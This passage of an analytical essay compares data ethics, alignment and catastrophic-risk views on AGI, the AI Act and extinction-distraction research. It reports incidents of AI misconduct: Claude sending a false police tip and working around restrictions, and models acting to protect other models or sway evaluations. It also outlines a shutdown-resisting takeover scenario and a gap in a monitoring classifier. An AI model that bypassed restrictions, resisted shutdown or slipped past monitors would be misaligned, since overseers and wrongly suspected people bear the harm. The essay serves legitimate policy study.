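Tranberg's own columns show that profit is not the only motive for building AGI. By her account, Altman and Musk founded OpenAI as a non-profit because they feared that a commercial giant would reach AGI first. In DataEthics.eu's *Our Biggest Problems Are Not Lack Of Intelligence* (2024), Telving adds that many people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe AGI could create a kind of utopia. This does little to weaken the case for a ban, since someone who expects to save the world may be harder to stop than someone who only wants to make money.

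The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Superintelligence, power and human rights* sets out futures in which companies, states, global cooperation or a mixture of actors control superintelligence. The complaint about profit would not apply to a publicly funded project, but the danger of being outmanoeuvred would, so a consistent ban would have to include governments.

The October column does not discuss what people would lose if AGI were not built. Telving thinks AGI might greatly improve drug development, healthcare planning and clean energy production. Telving also argues that war, poverty and climate change persist mainly because people's values and interests conflict, which more intelligence will not settle. That argument reduces the expected benefits, but not to near zero, because a new cancer drug would help patients whatever their politics. Tranberg's best answer is that well-defined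 systems could deliver much of this, since a model built only to design proteins does not need to be able to run a company. How much would be lost then depends on whether general systems are much better at research than specialised ones, which a ban would make difficult to find out.

Foreign competition is the hardest objection, and Tranberg raises it herself when she explains why the US avoids regulation. If only Denmark or the EU banned AGI, companies could develop it elsewhere, and Europe would depend even more on foreign technology. The EU could also bar companies that pursue AGI from selling their products in Europe. That would put pressure on them, but it would also cut Europeans off from services that many of them use daily.

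An international agreement would be better, and some people who know about weapons support the idea. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, a former UK defence secretary argues for prohibiting superintelligence and compares the danger with nuclear war. Countries have managed to limit nuclear weapons partly because inspectors can look for uranium and reactors. Very large data centres are also hard to hide, but from the outside, one that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that runs permitted services.

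Tranberg's support for open source complicates her case against building AGI. Once developers publish a model's parameters, anyone can copy them and continue the training, including people in countries without a ban. Her two positions are consistent only as long as open models remain well short of AGI.

### What has changed since 2023

AI has become much more capable since 2023, when Tranberg was writing about a chatbot that made things up. Leading models now work as agents on long tasks, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also produced new results in mathematics, so they arguably meet the half of her definition about new scientific knowledge. They still can't do every task that humans can. Genewein and colleagues write that human-level AGI was "far-fetched speculation" a decade ago and no longer is.

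DataEthics.eu's own articles were more sceptical about AGI in 2025. *The Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, which also names no author, calls it uncertain whether companies will ever achieve AGI. The article on agents cites a test from June 2025 in which the best agent failed 70% of its office tasks. Agents have improved since then, so that figure is a poor reason for complacency, and Tranberg's alarm of 2023 has held up better than the later doubts.

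Her claim that nobody supervises the companies has held up less well, at least in Europe. In April 2023 the AI Act was a draft that Tranberg wanted to extend to chatbots. The final Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Since 2 August 2025, that chapter has required providers of these models to keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

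The Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers and require them to withdraw a model from the market.

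The threshold also shows that a law can regulate very capable AI without defining AGI, by using a measurable quantity such as the amount of computing. This measure is crude, because better methods let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computing. The Act does not prohibit AGI. It largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a company may work towards AGI for years and might avoid many of the Act's duties if it kept the result for its own use.

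Some critics of the industry would rather improve rules like these than argue about AGI. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, take long-term risks seriously but argue that the outsized attention to AGI and superintelligence undermines the governance of existing powerful models. That criticism applies less to Tranberg than to most advocates of a ban, because she writes at least as much in her columns about children's apps, privacy and false information. But a campaign for a ban would compete with those issues for politicians' time, and a rule on chatbots in schools is much easier to pass.

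## How the framework differs from alignment and catastrophic-risk thinking

Tranberg wants the law to forbid AGI, as do some of the people most worried about human extinction. But data ethics grew out of concern about what companies do with data, while the fear of extinction is mostly about weapons and machines that nobody can control.

Tranberg does not appear to have published any criticism of alignment research or of extinction warnings, and her 2023 columns seem sympathetic to both. In November she wrote for DataEthics.eu that she shared Helen Toner's concern about Altman's pursuit of AGI, and she passed on Hogarth's warning that AGI could endanger humanity. A month earlier she had complained that too few people at DeepMind and OpenAI worked on making AI responsible, work that would include much of what researchers call alignment.

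Tranberg herself draws two contrasts, between profit and the good of humanity and between general and well-defined systems, but neither is a comparison with AI safety. Readers have to infer the other differences from DataEthics.eu's principles and safety researchers' writing.

### What can go wrong, and who answers for it

| | Human-centric data ethics | Alignment | Catastrophic-risk framing |
|---|---|---|---|
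| What can go wrong | An organisation profits at people's expense (Tranberg's own contrast) | A system does something its designers or users did not intend | Misuse or loss of control causes mass death, extinction or permanent loss of human control |
| Who is responsible | The organisation using the system, and its partners | Mainly the developer | Developers and governments |
| Main remedy | Rights, transparency and audits; for AGI, a ban (Tranberg's own proposal) | Better training, testing and monitoring | Security, limits on dangerous systems and international agreements; for some, a ban |

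Alignment researchers look for technical remedies. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes models that act against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or influence an evaluation. Once researchers have a concrete case, such as an agent that altered records or hid a code change, they can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

Alignment would not prevent every catastrophe, because a system that helps a terrorist design chemical weapons is aligned with its user. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe two routes to extinction, the first of which is accidents and misuse. Researchers showed in 2022 that an AI system for designing medicines could also generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

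In the second route, an AI system ends up with a flawed goal because it is hard to state exactly what we want. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and acquires resources, so it will tend to protect itself. If it can also improve its own abilities, it may quickly become far more capable than people. When people notice the flaw and try to switch the system off, it resists, and by then it may be able to stop them. Critics dispute these steps. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, describe the idea that AI could outgrow human control as highly contested.

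In this second story the AI system itself does the harm, whereas data ethics always holds responsible an organisation that can be named and perhaps fined. Tranberg's AGI columns combine the two views. She fears a machine that could outmanoeuvre people, but she blames OpenAI, Microsoft and their investors. This is consistent, since a company can be to blame for failing to contain a dangerous system.

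Alignment also leaves open whose values a system should follow. Thomas Telving, writing for DataEthics.eu in 2024, imagines the head of a charity whose employee has cancer and can no longer do the job well. The head can either dismiss the employee, who has no insurance and would lose their home, or cancel a project in South Africa, in which case several people would die. An AGI built on Kant's ethics would keep the employee, because Kant held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. One built on Mill's would dismiss the employee to save more lives. Neither better training nor DataEthics.eu's principles can settle which answer is right. The principles rank people above companies, but here both choices harm people.

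### A recommender that does what its owner wants

Suppose the owner of a video app wants teenagers to watch for as long as possible. The app's recommender keeps one girl watching past midnight by showing her videos about dieting. She had meant to stop after an hour but watches for three. The software is aligned with its owner because it has no hidden goal and carries out its instructions as the owner intended.

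It still fails the human-centric test. The company earns money from the two extra hours and the girl loses sleep, so she is not the first to benefit. The company would also struggle to answer DataEthics.eu's questions about influencing behaviour and exposing people's vulnerabilities.

An alignment researcher could reply that the recommender should be aligned with its user instead, but someone would still have to decide which of the user's wishes counts. The girl chose to watch each video, yet the next morning she would probably say she wished she had stopped. Data ethics has the same problem, because "benefit" can easily come to mean whatever adults think is good for her. DataEthics.eu's emphasis on self-determination suggests solving it by letting her set a limit in advance. Alignment techniques could help the recommender respect that limit, but they don't give the company a reason to offer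 one when it earns money from every hour she watches.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers a wider set of incidents on real websites, in most of which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal.

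This is an alignment failure in the ordinary sense, because the owner did not get what it wanted. DataEthics.eu's questionnaire might still have helped with the aftermath. It covers who is responsible and whether outsiders can audit the work, and the longer version also covers people whom a system affects indirectly. Here, those people include detectives who have to read tips and anyone whom a false tip might put under suspicion. A company that took these questions seriously might have assigned someone to check how its models affected outsiders, and might have found the tip sooner.

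The questionnaire probably would not have prevented the tip. Most of its questions concern how an organisation collects, uses and shares data, and they apply poorly to software that fills in a stranger's web form. Neither version covers human review, let alone approval before the software acts. A company also answers based on what it expects its system to do, and Anthropic had not expected this. The most relevant advice in DataEthics.eu's material is Hansen's principle that a system should be able to refuse to act.

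Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a technical safeguard the company had already built after earlier incidents in 2026. The safeguard is a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into acceptable and suspicious ones. If a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This can catch behaviour that nobody thought to ask about. But the classifier may miss a form sent by a model that already has permission to be online, because the model's access is expected and sending a form can look like ordinary browsing.

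After the incidents on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This crude remedy is closer to Gebru's advice to build systems with a clearly defined scope than to teaching a model to behave better.

Someone focused on catastrophic risk would care little about one spam message but a lot about a model that works around restrictions, because a more capable model might do the same with something dangerous. In data ethics, possible harm to a wrongly suspected person is reason enough to act.

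### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Some critics believe that this focus on future disasters leaves too little attention for people whom AI already harms. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) compare the warnings to a Buddhist tale in which a hare, hit on the head by a fruit, starts a stampede by announcing the end of the world. They argue that people give extinction disproportionate weight because it makes good headlines. They also see a conflict of interest when technology leaders who profit from AI lead the debate about its ethics. They still want people to take extinction seriously, alongside other concerns such as sharing the benefits of AI fairly.

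AlgorithmWatch's version is more philosophical. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi and colleagues criticise longtermism, which they define as the view that far-future effects should dominate decisions made today. Suppose a research grant lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and 10 quadrillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. By this reasoning, the grant saves 10 billion lives on average, more than the number of people alive today, and so takes priority over any hospital or anti-discrimination law.

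Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities in such calculations are personal judgements, not observed frequencies like those of coin tosses. They add that the calculations omit rights and dignity, which don't fit into them. They also argue that distant risks are convenient for companies, because profits continue if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't.

This is a good reason to distrust very precise calculations about the distant future, but a weaker reason to set aside the risk of extinction. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future people. The 1% is a guess, as any lower figure would be.

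Loi and colleagues also accuse AGI enthusiasts and pessimists of treating the technology as inevitable, leaving only the question of how to align it. This criticism doesn't apply to Tranberg, who wants to stop AGI.

Tranberg relies on Gebru, who, Swoboda and colleagues report, regards talk of existential risk as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Tranberg does not make this argument herself. Her October 2023 column for DataEthics.eu uses Hogarth, an AI investor, for the alarm and Gebru for the remedy, without mentioning the disagreement between them. A person can consistently share Hogarth's fear and prefer Gebru's solution.

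Swoboda and colleagues reply to the distraction argument by dividing it into four claims: that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, that it lets technology executives dominate policy debates, that it helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and that it leads politicians to legislate for future AI instead of present AI. For each claim, they ask whether the effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

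They find little support for the argument. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the argument predicts. They concede some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data, for example, may do little to prevent extinction.

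Their political evidence is thin because it comes largely from California and one presidential order. One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so the worry about conflicts of interest applies here too. The EU has since postponed the AI Act's duties for credit scoring while its rules for the most powerful general models took effect. Critics could cite this, but the EU gave practical reasons for the delay, so it does not show that fear of extinction led the EU to neglect loan applicants.

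Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

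Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
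| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted P-value indicates how easily chance could produce such a result, after correcting for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Only one of the seven changes is negative, and it just misses that threshold and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones throughout.

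The experiments suggest that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. They don't directly address Jecker and AlgorithmWatch's concern, though, because a participant can rate every risk as serious, while a parliament has to choose which bill to debate first. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point: the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

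Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. To show that this funding was a distraction, they would also need to show that the money would otherwise have gone to something like fighting discrimination by credit models. A donor worried about extinction might have spent it on preventing pandemics instead.

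### Where the camps meet

In December 2023 Telving argued in DataEthics.eu that misalignment is already here. One of his examples is Instagram, whose algorithms pushed self-harm content to young girls to increase the time they spent on the platform. Another is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated selling helped trigger a sudden fall in the stock market. He concluded that without robust alignment between AI and human values, such problems could grow as the technology advances.

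The Instagram case is misalignment only if the company wanted something other than more viewing time. It presumably did not want its users to hurt themselves, so Telving's reading is fair at first. But once managers know about the harm and do not change the algorithm, the software is no longer the main problem, and data ethics describes the failure better.

The two camps also hold similar views on prohibition. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. There is no clear evidence that Tranberg signed it. Her own proposal is broader and includes no conditions for lifting the ban. She would probably welcome the demand for public support, since she objects to a handful of companies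 making this decision for everyone.

Both proposals would intervene before anyone has built the system. One reason to act that early comes from Swoboda and colleagues, who doubt the common suggestion that people could simply switch off a dangerous superintelligence, because it could manipulate people and find resources without their help. The essay Keep The Future Human warns that AGI would undermine society, since there are far more ways to make a complex system worse than better. This second reason is closer to Tranberg's complaint about companies that want to "disrupt humanity".

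*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, probably comes closest to combining data ethics with catastrophic-risk thinking. They argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, up to the point where a system writes and runs its own code without anyone's approval. The rule that a person should keep control therefore applies to both privacy breaches and nuclear war. An agent that books travel, for example, needs someone's calendar and card details, which is a privacy risk even if it never disobeys. They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported over 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

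It would probably also have stopped the Philadelphia tip if an employee had needed to approve the form before Claude sent it. But people use agents largely to avoid this kind of supervision, and an employee who has to approve 300 actions a day will soon approve them without reading them.
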